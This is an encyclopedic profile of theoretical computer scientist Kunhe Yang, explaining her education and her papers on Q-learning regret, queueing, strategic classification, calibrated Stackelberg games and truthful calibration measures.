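# Kunhe Yang: career and research in learning theory, game theory and social choice

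## Education, doctorate and professional record

Kunhe Yang is a theoretical computer scientist whose work lies between machine learning and economics. She earned her bachelor's degree in the Yao Class, the selective computer science programme that Andrew Yao founded at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and did her doctoral research at the University of California, Berkeley, under Nika Haghtalab. The latest record of her position is from 4 June 2026, when the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab listed her among that year's PhD graduates and gave her next step as postdoctoral research at Stanford (BAIR, 2026).

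Yang studies what happens to a learning algorithm when the people or programs it deals with have aims of their own. For example, a loan applicant who knows that a bank's model favors low card balances may pay theirs down the day before applying, and a forecaster whose bonus depends on a score will find out what raises it. Much of the standard theory assumes that data comes from a source with no stake in the outcome. Yang asks which guarantees still hold without that assumption, and how to redesign the algorithm or the score where they fail.

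Her thesis is titled *Designing and Evaluating AI Systems in Strategic and Agentic Environments*, according to her profile for the 2025–26 academic job market, which gives 2026 as the expected year. The profile is one of forty-one in *SIGecom Job Market Candidate Profiles 2026* (Gkatzelis and Hartline, 2025), a collection from people seeking junior faculty posts in economics and computation, and the only one indexed under AI alignment. It is unclear whether she had filed the thesis by the summer. *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), a June list of Berkeley theses, does not include hers, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits those of several other people in the BAIR showcase.

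"Designing" and "evaluating" in the title match the two parts of the research summary in her profile. The first part is about learning good policies from feedback that is sparse, varied and shaped by the interests of whoever gives it. The second is about performance measures that people cannot benefit from gaming.

### Terms from learning theory and economics

Five ideas recur throughout her papers. *Online learning* is learning in rounds, where the learner must decide before it sees each outcome. A spam filter that has to sort each message before the user reacts to it is in this position. The usual yardstick is *regret*, the gap between what the learner earned over all rounds and what a benchmark, such as the best fixed choice, would have earned. If the learner picks action aₜ in round t, and action a would have paid rₜ(a) in that round, its regret after T rounds is

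maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ).

Some regret is unavoidable because the benchmark benefits from hindsight. Theorists want regret to grow more slowly than T, so that the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Regret of order √T is a common target, and order log T is much better.

In a *Stackelberg game*, one player, the principal, commits to a strategy, and then the other, the agent, responds to it. For example, a park service fixes its patrol routes, and poachers watch the patrols before choosing where to hunt. The park service should choose its routes with the poachers' response in mind.

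A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days when they put the chance of rain at 70%. This is a weaker property than it sounds, because someone who forecasts the yearly average every day is calibrated if the average is right, but gives no information about tomorrow in particular.

*Social choice theory* is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Its best-known topic is voting rules, and its central difficulty is that ballots that only rank the options don't show how strongly voters feel about them.

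### Undergraduate research: Q-learning and queues

Yang was in her fifth year at Berkeley in December 2025, so she began her doctorate in 2021. Two of her papers predate it. The first came out of undergraduate research with Lin Yang of UCLA, and *Kunhe Yang*, her page in dblp, the standard computer science bibliography, lists it as a 2020 preprint.

The paper, *Q-learning with Logarithmic Regret*, with Lin Yang and Simon Du, is about reinforcement learning, in which a program moves through a series of states, picks an action in each and collects rewards. Q-learning, one of the field's oldest methods, keeps one number for each pair of state and action: an estimate of the total reward to come if the program takes that action there and acts as well as possible afterwards. It never builds a model of how the environment moves from state to state. In 2018 Chi Jin and colleagues had proved that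 a version of Q-learning with deliberately optimistic estimates has regret of order √T over T steps. Yang and her co-authors showed that the same algorithm does far better if, in every state, the best action beats each inferior one by at least some fixed margin Δ. Its regret is then at most of order

(S · A · poly(H) / Δ) · log(SAT),

for S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, where poly(H) stands for a fixed power of H. The difference is large. Between ten thousand and a million steps, √T rises from 100 to 1,000, while the natural logarithm of T rises from about 9 to about 14.

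The argument relies mainly on optimism. The algorithm keeps its estimates at or above the true values and always takes the action with the highest estimate. If it takes an inferior action, that action's estimate must be at least as high as the best action's estimate, which is at least the best action's true value. The inferior action's estimate therefore exceeds its own true value by at least Δ. Estimates tighten as visits accumulate, so errors this large can happen only a limited number of times. The proof sorts the errors by size and counts how often each size can occur.

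This was the first finite-time guarantee of logarithmic regret for a method that builds no model of its environment. The bound's dependence on S, A and T is within a factor of log(SA) of the best that any algorithm could achieve. When Δ is tiny, the older √T bound is stronger because the new bound involves dividing by Δ.

Her second early paper, *Nudge: Stochastically Improving upon FCFS* (2021), is about queues rather than learning. She wrote it with Isaac Grosof, Ziv Scully and Mor Harchol-Balter of Carnegie Mellon University. First-come, first-served (FCFS) is the most common way to run a queue, and theory had seemed to support it. When very long jobs are rare enough (the "light-tailed" case), no other policy makes the probability of extremely long delays fall at a faster exponential rate. Researchers had conjectured the stronger claim that no policy could improve even the constant in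 front of that exponential.

The Nudge policy refutes the conjecture with a very small change. It serves jobs in order of arrival, except that when a small job arrives directly behind a large one, the two swap places. A large job moves back at most once. Suppose a ten-minute job arrives with twenty minutes of work ahead of it, and a one-minute job arrives two minutes later. In order of arrival, the large job finishes 30 minutes after it arrives and the small one 29 minutes after. With the swap, the small job finishes after 19 minutes, which is ten minutes sooner, and the large one after 31, which is one minute later.

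The result was hard to prove because of that lost minute, which falls on the job that has already waited longer. Someone who cares only about delays above 30 minutes would say the swap made things worse. If small jobs could overtake without limit, as they do under policies that always serve the shortest job first, some large jobs would wait a very long time. The paper proves that with a single swap, and with cut-offs for "small" and "large" that suit the distribution of job sizes, the share of jobs that take longer than t falls for every t, so every percentile and the average improve. No earlier policy had been proven to do this. The operator must be able to tell small jobs from large ones when they arrive. The paper won the Best Paper Award at SIGMETRICS 2021, the main conference on the performance of computer systems.

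### First papers at Berkeley

At Berkeley, Yang turned to online learning, her adviser's specialty. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Smoothed Adversaries* (2022), with Haghtalab, Yanjun Han and Abhishek Shetty, starts from the long-known fact that some problems are easy with random data but impossible when an opponent picks the data. For example, a learner might have to say whether each point on a line lies to the left or right of a hidden cut-off. With random points, this is about the simplest task in the field. But an opponent can always place the next point in the middle of the range where the cut-off could still be, then declare the learner's answer wrong. The learner is then wrong every time, even though some cut-off fits all the answers the opponent has given.

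The adversary in this example needs unlimited precision. *Smoothed* analysis limits that precision. In each round the adversary chooses a probability distribution based on everything that has happened so far, and the next point is drawn at random from it. The distribution's density may not exceed 1/σ times the uniform density anywhere. When σ is 1, the points are uniformly random, and as σ approaches 0, the limit on the adversary disappears. Earlier work by Haghtalab, Tim Roughgarden and Shetty had shown that a learner can achieve regret of about √(T · d · log(1/σ)) in this setting, where d, the VC dimension, measures how rich the class of candidate rules is. However, a computer could not run their method in reasonable time.

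Yang and her co-authors supplied computationally efficient algorithms. These use an "oracle", a routine that takes a batch of labelled examples and returns the rule that fits them best, as ordinary offline machine learning does. For yes-or-no predictions, the learner adds a random number of invented examples with random labels to the real history in each round, asks the oracle for the best fit to the mixture, and uses that rule for the next prediction. The invented examples keep the rule from changing sharply when a real example is added, so an adversary gains little by trying to anticipate it. The regret is of order √(T · d · σ^(−1/2)) for yes-or-no predictions and √(T · d / σ) for real-valued ones. Online learning against a smoothed adversary is therefore about as easy computationally as offline learning, although Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren had shown in 2016 that this is false against a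 worst-case adversary. The efficient algorithms have weaker regret bounds than the older one. At σ = 1/10,000, the logarithm in the older bound is about 9, while the σ^(−1/2) that replaces it for yes-or-no predictions is 100. NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, selected the paper for an oral presentation.

She also returned to reinforcement learning, in *Optimal Conservative Offline RL with General Function Approximation via Augmented Lagrangian* (2023), with Paria Rashidinejad, Hanlin Zhu, Stuart Russell and Jiantao Jiao. An offline learner works from a fixed record of past decisions, such as hospital files, and cannot try anything new. A treatment can look excellent only because the record contains a few lucky cases of it. The usual remedy is to be conservative, either by staying close to what the record covers well or by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. But uncertainty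 is hard to measure when the learner is a neural network or a similarly flexible model, and the earlier methods that came with proofs were intractable, relied on very strong assumptions, or needed more data than necessary.

Instead of measuring uncertainty, the paper's method learns a weight for each pair of state and action, which is how much more often a good policy would visit the pair than the recorded decisions did. A policy cannot leave a state more often than it enters it, so the weights must satisfy a kind of conservation law, but weights fitted to a finite sample may violate it. The method enforces the law with an augmented Lagrangian, a standard optimisation technique that adds a growing penalty for violations. The paper proves that this is sufficient for the error to shrink at the best possible rate, in proportion to 1/√N for N records, with data that need to cover only the policy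 that the learner is compared with. It also offers a new explanation of older methods, in which penalties added to make a learner cautious may have helped because they kept the weights consistent. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) gave the paper a spotlight.

Neither Berkeley paper includes an agent with interests of its own; the smoothed adversary is a mathematical worst case. Nearly all her papers from 2023 on include people or programs that have their own interests.

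### Collaborators and visits

Haghtalab co-authored seven of the fourteen papers in the table below. Three of those are also with Mingda Qiao: one on whether calibration measures reward honest forecasts, one on platforms that steer people into working together, and one on persuasion when private messages may leak. Chara Podimata worked with Haghtalab and Yang on *Calibrated Stackelberg Games*, in which the agent responds to forecasts of the principal's actions. The three also wrote a paper with Nivasini Ananthakrishnan on whether a better-informed player does better than the other player when both are learning.

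In the summer of 2022, Yang visited the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), where Avrim Blum hosted her. In February 2023, she, Blum and Saba Ahmadi released a preprint on strategic classification, the classification of people who can change their observable features to get a better decision. She continued this work in 2024 with Ahmadi and Hanrui Zhang, and in 2025 with Han Shao and Shuo Xie in a paper on whether decision-makers should reveal their classifiers. Other researchers extended the work in *Online Learning with Improving Agents* (2026), which studies people who respond to a classifier by actually improving and cites all three papers. Yang also wrote with Zhang alone about the computational side of Bayesian persuasion, the standard model of how to choose what to reveal to someone to influence their decision.

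Ariel Procaccia, a specialist in social choice, hosted Yang at Harvard in the summer of 2025. He and Blum, her other host, had jointly supervised the doctorate of her adviser, Haghtalab, at Carnegie Mellon. Procaccia also supervised the doctorate of Paul Gölz, who wrote the paper on the distortion of AI alignment with Haghtalab and Yang. That paper uses tools from voting theory, which is part of Procaccia's field.

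### Honours and publications

In 2023 Meta named Yang a finalist for its research fellowship for PhD students, in the track for economics and computation. In 2025 she took part in Rising Stars in EECS, a career workshop that MIT started for researchers in electrical engineering and computer science who are seeking academic posts. The workshop's page on her, *Kunhe Yang*, features the distortion paper. Besides the SIGMETRICS award, three of her papers received an oral or spotlight slot, which conferences give to a small share of the papers they accept. Two papers, *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* and the one on collaboration platforms, were on the programme of the Econometric Society's 2024 interdisciplinary meeting on economics and AI.

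Theoretical computer scientists usually list authors alphabetically, and eleven of the fourteen papers below do so, which puts Yang's name at or near the end regardless of what she contributed. The exceptions are the two papers from before Berkeley and the one on offline reinforcement learning. She is the first author on the Q-learning paper.

| Year | Paper | Venue | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
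| 2021 | Q-learning with Logarithmic Regret | AISTATS | Lin F. Yang, Simon S. Du |
| 2021 | Nudge: Stochastically Improving upon FCFS | SIGMETRICS (Best Paper) | Isaac Grosof, Ziv Scully, Mor Harchol-Balter |
| 2022 | Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Smoothed Adversaries | NeurIPS (oral) | Nika Haghtalab, Yanjun Han, Abhishek Shetty |
| 2023 | Optimal Conservative Offline RL with General Function Approximation via Augmented Lagrangian | ICLR (spotlight) | Paria Rashidinejad, Hanlin Zhu, Stuart Russell, Jiantao Jiao |
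| 2023 | Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification | EC | Saba Ahmadi, Avrim Blum |
| 2023 | Calibrated Stackelberg Games | NeurIPS (spotlight) | Nika Haghtalab, Chara Podimata |
| 2024 | Strategic Littlestone Dimension | NeurIPS | Saba Ahmadi, Hanrui Zhang |
| 2024 | Is Knowledge Power? | NeurIPS | Nivasini Ananthakrishnan, Nika Haghtalab, Chara Podimata |
| 2024 | Truthfulness of Calibration Measures | NeurIPS | Nika Haghtalab, Mingda Qiao, Eric Zhao |
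| 2024 | Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response | NeurIPS | Hanrui Zhang |
| 2024 | Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion | Preprint | Nika Haghtalab, Mingda Qiao |
| 2025 | Platforms for Efficient and Incentive-Aware Collaboration | SODA | Nika Haghtalab, Mingda Qiao |
| 2025 | Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification? | ICML | Han Shao, Shuo Xie |
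| 2025 | Distortion of AI Alignment | NeurIPS | Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab |

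## Learning against people who respond strategically

A park service planning its patrols may not know what the poachers are after. If the two interact every day, the service can try different patrols and learn from how the poachers respond. Algorithms for this existed well before 2023, but most were designed for an agent (here, the poachers) who knows the exact strategy of the principal (the park service) in every round, including the probability of a patrol at each site, and plays the best response to it. Other work assumed that the agent ran one particular learning algorithm, and even that algorithm's step size could affect how well the principal did.

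In *Calibrated Stackelberg Games*, Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang (2023) drop the assumption that the agent sees the principal's strategy before acting. Instead, the agent forecasts the strategy, plays the best response to its forecast, and then observes the strategy or an action drawn from it. The forecasts must be calibrated, but the agent may produce them by any method.

### Why a wrong forecast matters

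A small game shows what is at stake. Each cell gives the principal's payoff, then the agent's.

| | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Principal plays Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Principal plays Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The principal earns one more from Up than from Down, whatever the agent does. Without commitment, the agent therefore expects Up and plays Left, and the principal gets 2. Vincent Conitzer's *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) uses a game with the same structure to show what a principal gains by committing to a random mixture. If the principal commits to playing Up with probability p, the agent earns p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so it prefers Right whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.49, the principal gets 0.49 × 4 + 0.51 × 3 = 3.49. As p approaches 0.5 from below, the principal's payoff approaches 3.5. This limit is the game's *Stackelberg value*, the most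 that a principal who knows the agent's payoffs can earn from an agent who sees the strategy, responds optimally and breaks ties in the principal's favor.

Now suppose the agent has to forecast p and guesses 0.52. It plays Left, and the principal gets 0.49 × 2 + 0.51 × 1 = 1.49, which is worse than never committing. Had the principal played Up with probability 0.45, it would have given up 0.04, but the agent would still have played Right after a forecast three points too high. The problem is general because the principal's payoff changes linearly with its strategy as long as the agent's response stays the same. The theoretically best strategy therefore usually lies at the point where the response switches.

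### The calibration condition

The condition on the agent groups rounds by the action that the agent's forecast leads it to play. Take any interval of rounds and any agent action i. Let fᵢ be the share of those rounds in which the forecast leads to i, p̄ᵢ the average forecast in them, and h̄ᵢ the average strategy the principal really played in them. The calibration error for i is

fᵢ · maxⱼ |p̄ᵢ(j) − h̄ᵢ(j)|,

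where j runs over the principal's actions. An agent is *adaptively calibrated* with rate r if, with high probability, this error is at most r(n) for every action and every interval of n rounds, and r(n) falls to zero as n grows. (The full definition also allows a small constant error.)

This is weaker than textbook calibration in that it pools all forecasts that lead to the same action. But it is also stronger in that it covers every interval, so an agent cannot make up for bad forecasts this month with a good record from last year.

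In the small game, the condition limits how often the agent can wrongly play Left. Any forecast that leads to Left gives Up a probability of at least 0.5. If the principal keeps playing Up with some probability p below 0.5, those forecasts are too high by at least 0.5 − p on average, so the agent can play Left in at most a share r/(0.5 − p) of the rounds. Each such round lowers the principal's payoff by 2. If r is 0.005, the agent might play Left half the time at p = 0.49, and the principal is guaranteed only 2.49. At p = 0.45 the guarantee is 3.25, and it is highest at p = 0.4, where it reaches 3.3. As r shrinks, the principal can choose p closer to 0.5, and the best guarantee rises towards 3.5.

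### How the principal learns

A principal who doesn't know the agent's payoffs also doesn't know where the switching points are. The algorithm of Haghtalab and colleagues explores, then commits. It requires the principal to know its own payoffs and an upper bound on the agent's error rate r.

1. The principal draws strategies at random and tests whether each lies well inside a region where the agent's response stays the same. To test a strategy, it plays several nearby ones for many rounds each and notes the agent's most frequent response to each. If the responses all agree, it keeps the strategy as a starting point.
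2. From each starting point, it searches for the strategy with the highest payoff that draws the same response and keeps a set distance from the edge of the region. It locates the edge by running the same test as it goes.
3. It tests each result again and discards those that fail, because a badly placed starting point can spoil the search.
4. It plays the best surviving strategy in all remaining rounds.

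The repetition is necessary because a calibrated agent can be wrong in any single round. Only its behaviour over a long block is informative.

With this algorithm, the principal's average payoff approaches at least the Stackelberg value V\* as the number of rounds T grows. No algorithm can do better in the long run. If the principal has m actions, the agent has k, and the principal's largest payoff is U, then the principal's average payoff is at most about V\* + U · m · k · r(T). The forecasts that lead the agent to choose a given action average out to a strategy to which that action is a best response, and the principal earns at most V\* against a best response. Calibration keeps the principal's actual play close to that average. By contrast, Mark Braverman and colleagues, and later Yuan Deng and colleagues, had shown that a principal can earn well above V\* from agents who merely have low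 regret, by creating patterns that lure them into bad choices.

The positive half of the result assumes that the set of strategies to which the agent's desired action is a best response contains a ball of some radius η, which leaves room for a safety margin. The guaranteed rate of learning is also very slow. If the agent's error falls as n^(−β), the bound on the principal's shortfall has two terms, one of order T^(−1/14) · log T and one printed as T^(−1/(14β)). The second exponent looks like a misprint, since it would make badly calibrated agents easier to learn from, and balancing the losses in the proof gives T^(−β/14). With the corrected exponent and β = 1/2, halving the bound would take 2²⁸ (about 270 million) times as many rounds. The theorem shows that learning is possible, but a practical method would have to be much faster.

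β = 1/2 is the natural case because Haghtalab and colleagues also give the agent a forecasting method whose error over any n rounds falls roughly as 1/√n. The method keeps a running tally of how far the forecasts have missed, for every starting round, agent action, principal action and direction of error. It puts more weight on the larger tallies and picks each forecast so that the weighted total can grow very little, whatever the principal does next. The number of actions enters the error only through a logarithm. The classical approach, which lays a grid over all possible forecasts, has an error that grows exponentially with the number of the principal's actions. The agent benefits too: in the long run it could not have gained by replacing one of its actions with another in every round where it played it. Georgy Noarov and colleagues have since extended the idea from grouping forecasts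 by best response to grouping them by arbitrary events.

A later version of the paper covers agents who are calibrated only over the whole history. Such agents can be slow to notice a change. After 10,000 rounds in which the principal played Up half the time, an agent could fail to react to 100 straight rounds of Up and still have a total error of about 0.005. The principal can handle this by making each test block longer than the last, which takes a polynomial number of rounds. This method fails against agents who only have low regret over the whole history. William Brown and colleagues had proved that learning against such agents can take exponentially long.

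### Applicants who change their features

The results on calibrated agents also apply to strategic classification, where the principal is a decision-maker such as a bank and the agents are applicants. Yang's papers with Saba Ahmadi on that subject return to the assumption that agents see the principal's choice. The difficulty is that the principal can't see the agents as they really are.

In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023) use a *manipulation graph* to represent how applicants can change their apparent features. Each node is a set of features, and an edge joins two nodes if an applicant with one set can appear to have the other. In each round the decision-maker publishes a rule, and an applicant whom the rule would reject moves to a neighbouring node that the rule accepts, if there is one. The decision-maker sees only the applicant's final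 node, and then learns whether the applicant was qualified.

Suppose that one rule in a known list of 100 would make no mistakes once applicants had responded to it. If nobody could manipulate, the decision-maker could follow the majority vote of the remaining rules and make at most six mistakes, because each mistake would eliminate at least half of those rules. This argument fails when applicants can manipulate. For example, suppose a central node is connected to 100 outer nodes, and each rule accepts only one node, a different outer node for each rule. A qualified applicant arrives at the centre. Every rule on its own would have accepted them, because they would have moved to the outer node it accepts. But no node gets more than one vote, so the majority rejects everybody. This mistake eliminates no rule, so if the same applicant kept returning, the decision-maker could repeat it without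 limit.

Counting votes after allowing for the applicants' moves does not help, because the majority then accepts the centre, and an unqualified applicant from an outer node can move there and get in. The wrong rule is the one that accepts the applicant's original node, but the decision-maker saw the applicant only at the centre and cannot tell which rule that is.

The remedy is to accept on a much smaller vote. If no node has more than Δ neighbours, the decision-maker accepts a node when at least 1/(Δ+2) of the remaining rules do. When it accepts an unqualified applicant, it drops every rule that accepts the node where they appeared. When it rejects a qualified one, that person could reach no accepted node, so each of the at most Δ+1 nodes within their reach had less than 1/(Δ+2) of the vote. At least 1/(Δ+2) of the rules therefore accept none of those nodes, and the decision-maker drops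 those rules. Each mistake removes at least 1/(Δ+2) of the remaining rules and never the perfect one, so a decision-maker that starts with |H| rules makes at most (Δ+2) · ln|H| mistakes. In the star-shaped example, an adversary can force any deterministic method to make Δ − 1 mistakes. With 100 outer nodes, the lowest number of mistakes a deterministic method can guarantee is between 99 and 469, compared with six when nobody can manipulate.

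If no rule is perfect and the best one makes OPT mistakes, a weighted version of the method makes at most e(Δ+2)(ln|H| + OPT) mistakes, and an adversary can force Δ · OPT. In the star, a deterministic decision-maker can therefore be wrong about every applicant while some rule on its list is wrong about one in a hundred.

Randomising helps if the decision-maker reveals the result of the draw. When applicants know only their chances of acceptance at each node, the number of mistakes can still be Δ/4 or Δ/2 times OPT, depending on the penalty for moving. When the decision-maker draws a rule and publishes it before the applicant responds, the factor of Δ disappears. Regret is then at most of order T^(2/3) · (ln|H|)^(1/3) against an adversary who fixes the sequence of applicants in advance, and roughly T^(3/4) · (ln|H|)^(1/4) against one who adapts. The algorithms occasionally publish a rule that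 accepts everyone. Nobody then has a reason to change their features, so the decision-maker sees the true ones and can work out how every rule on the list would have done. Secrecy is still useful against the adversary, who must choose each applicant before the draw. Applicants only want to be accepted, so their responses are easier to predict when they know the rule.

Yang, Han Shao and Shuo Xie examine the opposite case in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), where applicants can't see the current rule, so they respond to past ones. If their memory of old rules fades by a factor γ each round, an adversary can force on the order of 1/(1 − γ) mistakes, as long as there are at least that many candidate rules. With γ = 0.99, that is about 100. If applicants instead favour whatever has worked best on average so far, the number of mistakes can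 grow without limit, even with two candidate rules and three nodes.

### An exact count of mistakes

The 2023 bounds depend on Δ and the number of rules, which can be poor measures of how hard a problem is. In a graph where every node connects to every other, Δ may be infinite. But any rule that accepts even one node in effect accepts everybody, since everybody can move there. The only possible outcomes are to accept everybody or reject everybody, so the learner knows which is right after one mistake.

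*Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024) replaces the bounds with an exact answer for deterministic methods when a perfect rule exists. It builds on Nick Littlestone's 1988 result for the case without manipulation. Littlestone considered a tree of questions in which an adversary can declare either answer wrong at each step, while some rule remains consistent with everything the adversary has said along the path. The depth of the deepest such tree is the number of mistakes the best learner makes.

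With manipulation, the tree needs more branches. For an applicant who starts at node x, the decision-maker may wrongly reject them at x, or wrongly accept them at x or any node within reach. The decision-maker learns more from a wrong rejection, because the applicant has not moved and their true features are known. A wrongly accepted applicant may have come from any node that leads to the one where they appeared, so a rule remains possible if it would have rejected an applicant from at least one of those nodes. With these changes, the depth of the deepest tree again equals the lowest achievable number of mistakes, for every list of rules and every graph. The optimal method accepts applicants at a node exactly when a wrong acceptance there would reduce the depth of the remaining tree. In the fully connected graph, the depth is 1, as expected.

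The paper's bounds are less tight when no rule is perfect. The new upper bound still multiplies the depth by the largest number of moves open to any applicant, and no known lower bound shows that this factor is necessary. Ahmadi and colleagues also study the case where the decision-maker knows only a family of graphs that contains the true one. They gave the first positive results for this case when the decision-maker sees only the altered features.

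They left open what a randomised learner can achieve when a perfect rule exists. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) largely settles the worst case. For rules with ordinary Littlestone dimension d, the expected number of mistakes over T rounds is of order √(T · d) or d · Δ, whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors. Randomising therefore helps early on, but in the worst case the advantage disappears after about d · Δ² rounds, when the bound becomes d · Δ.

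### When the other side plans ahead

Every agent so far takes the principal's behaviour as given and does its best in the current round, without considering what its response will teach the principal. In the small game, the agent would gain by considering this. If it played Left whatever the principal did, a principal learning by trial would conclude that the agent always plays Left and would settle on Up. That gives the agent 1, compared with 0.51 from an honest response to p = 0.49. The calibration condition rules out this strategy, because an agent that best-responds to calibrated forecasts can't go on playing Left against a principal who keeps playing Down.

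*Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) removes that restriction. Both players choose an algorithm for the whole repeated game, and the outcome must be an equilibrium, in which neither could gain in the long run by switching to another algorithm. One player knows the payoffs, while the other knows only which games are possible and may also have an imperfect hint about which one they are playing.

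The informed player always has an equilibrium in which it earns its Stackelberg value, but in some cases no equilibrium gives the uninformed player its own Stackelberg value. The proof uses two equally likely games. The payoffs in the version without a hint are below. The informed player chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Uninformed plays C | Uninformed plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1, informed plays A | 16, 1 | 16, −32 |
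| Game 1, informed plays B | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Game 2, informed plays A | 1, 1 | 0, −32 |
| Game 2, informed plays B | 0.9, 0 | 0.1, 2 |

If the uninformed player knew the game and could commit, it would choose C in game 1 and earn 1, since the informed player always prefers A there. In game 2 it would choose D, the informed player would answer with B, and the uninformed player would earn 2, for an average of 1.5 across the two games. But the informed player gets only 0.1 from that outcome in game 2, and it can get 1 by playing A as if this were game 1. The uninformed player can't tell the games apart from its own payoffs, which are the same in both, and it loses 32 if it tries D against A. It is better off staying with C and earning 1. A hint does not solve the problem if it could be wrong, because the same construction with larger payoffs gives the same result.

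Ananthakrishnan and colleagues construct a variant in which the uninformed player works out which game it is in, but still no equilibrium gives it the Stackelberg value. If the uninformed player used what it learned, the informed player would switch to an algorithm that revealed less. This problem does not arise when the information comes from outside the game and becomes accurate over time. If neither player starts out fully informed, the one with the worse hint can end up with the advantage, because its own payoffs may reveal the game after a single round.

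The two papers are therefore compatible. An uninformed principal can reach V\* against an agent committed to calibrated forecasting, but may fail against one who is free to mislead. Against a principal who already knows the game and plays the optimal strategy every round, an agent can hardly do better than to behave in a calibrated way, and this pairing is essentially the equilibrium that proves the informed player's half of the result. Calibrated behaviour puts the agent at a disadvantage when the principal is still learning. Which assumption fits depends on the agent. A loan applicant who appears once has no reason to give up a loan to mislead the bank about future applicants, while a single large trading partner may have strong reasons to mislead.

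The impossibility result is also a worst case, and it relies on a contrived pair of games. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) studies the average game instead and finds that an uninformed leader can learn effectively against a fully informed follower in most games. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) studies how a player can steer an opponent with low regret to the Stackelberg outcome. It leaves open which kinds of learning algorithm a player can steer this way, and what happens when neither side knows the payoffs.

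## Rewarding honest forecasts and steering collaboration

The agents in *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* act on their own forecasts, so they bear the consequences of their mistakes. Many forecasters instead work for other people, and their income or reputation depends on a score. If the score measures calibration, an honest forecaster can score worse than a dishonest one.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.5 probability of heads for each of 100 fair coin flips, and 56 land heads. No forecast could have been better, but there were 6 more heads than the forecasts implied. The forecaster then has to predict 12 events that they know will not happen. Honest forecasts of 0 would leave the excess at 6, while dishonest forecasts of 0.5 would each reduce it by 0.5, bringing it to zero. Exactly 56 of the 112 events forecast at 0.5 would then have happened, so the record would look perfect even though the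 last 12 forecasts misled anyone who relied on them.

### Which scores reward honesty

A calibration measure is a formula that turns T forecasts and their outcomes into a penalty between 0 and T. The best-known one, the expected calibration error (ECE), groups the events by forecast and adds up the size of the excess in each group:

ECE = Σₐ |Σ (xₜ − pₜ)|,

where the inner sum covers the rounds with forecast pₜ = a, and xₜ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the coin example, the honest forecaster's ECE is 6 and the dishonest one's is 0.

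Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) began the systematic study of this problem in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*. They consider a forecaster who knows the true probability of each event, given everything that has happened so far. A measure is *truthful* if reporting that probability minimises the expected penalty. It is (α, β)-truthful if the honest forecaster's expected penalty is at most α · OPT + β, where OPT is the lowest expected penalty any strategy can achieve.

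A penalty that is always zero is truthful, so a useful measure must also be *complete* and *sound*. Completeness requires a zero penalty for forecasts that are certain and right, and a penalty that grows more slowly than T for someone who gives the correct probability of a repeated coin flip. Soundness requires a penalty proportional to T for someone who always gives the same wrong probability, or who is certain and wrong every time.

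None of the existing measures that the paper examined met all three requirements. For those that were complete and sound, the table gives the penalties on the sequences used to show that these measures fail the third requirement.

| Measure | Honest forecaster | Strategic forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, maximum swap regret | order T | 0 |
| Smooth calibration error, distance from calibration, interval calibration, Laplace-kernel calibration | order √T | 0 |
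| U-calibration | order √T | at most a constant |

The sequence behind the second row repeats a block of three events: a fair coin flip, an event that cannot happen and an event that must happen. The strategic forecaster says 0.5 for the flip, then also says 0.5 for the impossible event if the coin lands heads, or for the certain one if it lands tails. In every block, exactly one of the two events forecast at 0.5 happens.

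ECE does worse because it puts forecasts of 0.50 and 0.51 in separate groups. If the uncertain events all have slightly different probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4, each honest forecast forms its own group and misses by at least 1/4. With 300 events, 100 of them uncertain, the honest forecaster's ECE is at least 25. The strategic forecaster predicts 0.5 for every uncertain event, balances each block as before and gets an ECE of zero.

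The smooth calibration error avoids this fault. It gives each forecast value a weight between −1 and 1, requires nearby values to have similar weights, and uses the weights that make the total error largest. But a forecaster can game it even when no event is certain. For independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, honest forecasts always produce an error of order √T, while some other strategy keeps the error to order (log T)^(3/2). With fair coins, the forecaster says 0.5 for the first half of the sequence. If heads are ahead, they then say slightly more than 0.5 until the excess disappears, and repeat this on the remaining rounds. The errors cancel because the forecasts are so close together.

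Proper scoring rules, such as the squared error, are truthful by design but not complete. An honest forecaster of 100 fair coin flips gets a total squared error of 25 however the coins land, because the penalty reflects the unpredictability of the events as well as poor calibration.

### Scoring a random sample

The measure that Haghtalab, Qiao, Yang and Zhao propose is the *subsampled smooth calibration error* (SSCE). It includes each round in a sample with probability 1/2, computes the smooth calibration error (smCE) of the sample, and averages over all possible samples S:

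SSCE(x, p) = E_S [ smCE(x|S, p|S) ].

Sampling makes it harder to cancel an earlier error. The forecaster can balance the full record, but a typical sample includes some of the original flips without the false forecasts that offset them. In the coin example, the honest record has an SSCE of about 3.3 and the dishonest one about 2.1, compared with 6 and 0 under ECE. Before the coins land, the expected SSCE is about 2.8 for an honest forecaster and about 2.1 for one who could always cancel the excess afterwards, so lying still reduces the measured error, but by much less than under ECE.

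The main theorem is that this holds in general. SSCE is (O(1), 0)-truthful, so honesty is within a constant factor of the best strategy on every sequence. The proof compares the SSCE of both strategies with the total variance V of the events, which is the sum of p(1 − p) over their true probabilities. When V is at least 1, honest forecasts have an SSCE of at most order √V. Other strategies can't do much better because, whatever the forecaster predicts for an uncertain event, the outcome will sometimes differ from the forecast by at least 0.5. If there are N such misses, sampling adds noise of order √N, and N tends to grow at least as fast as V.

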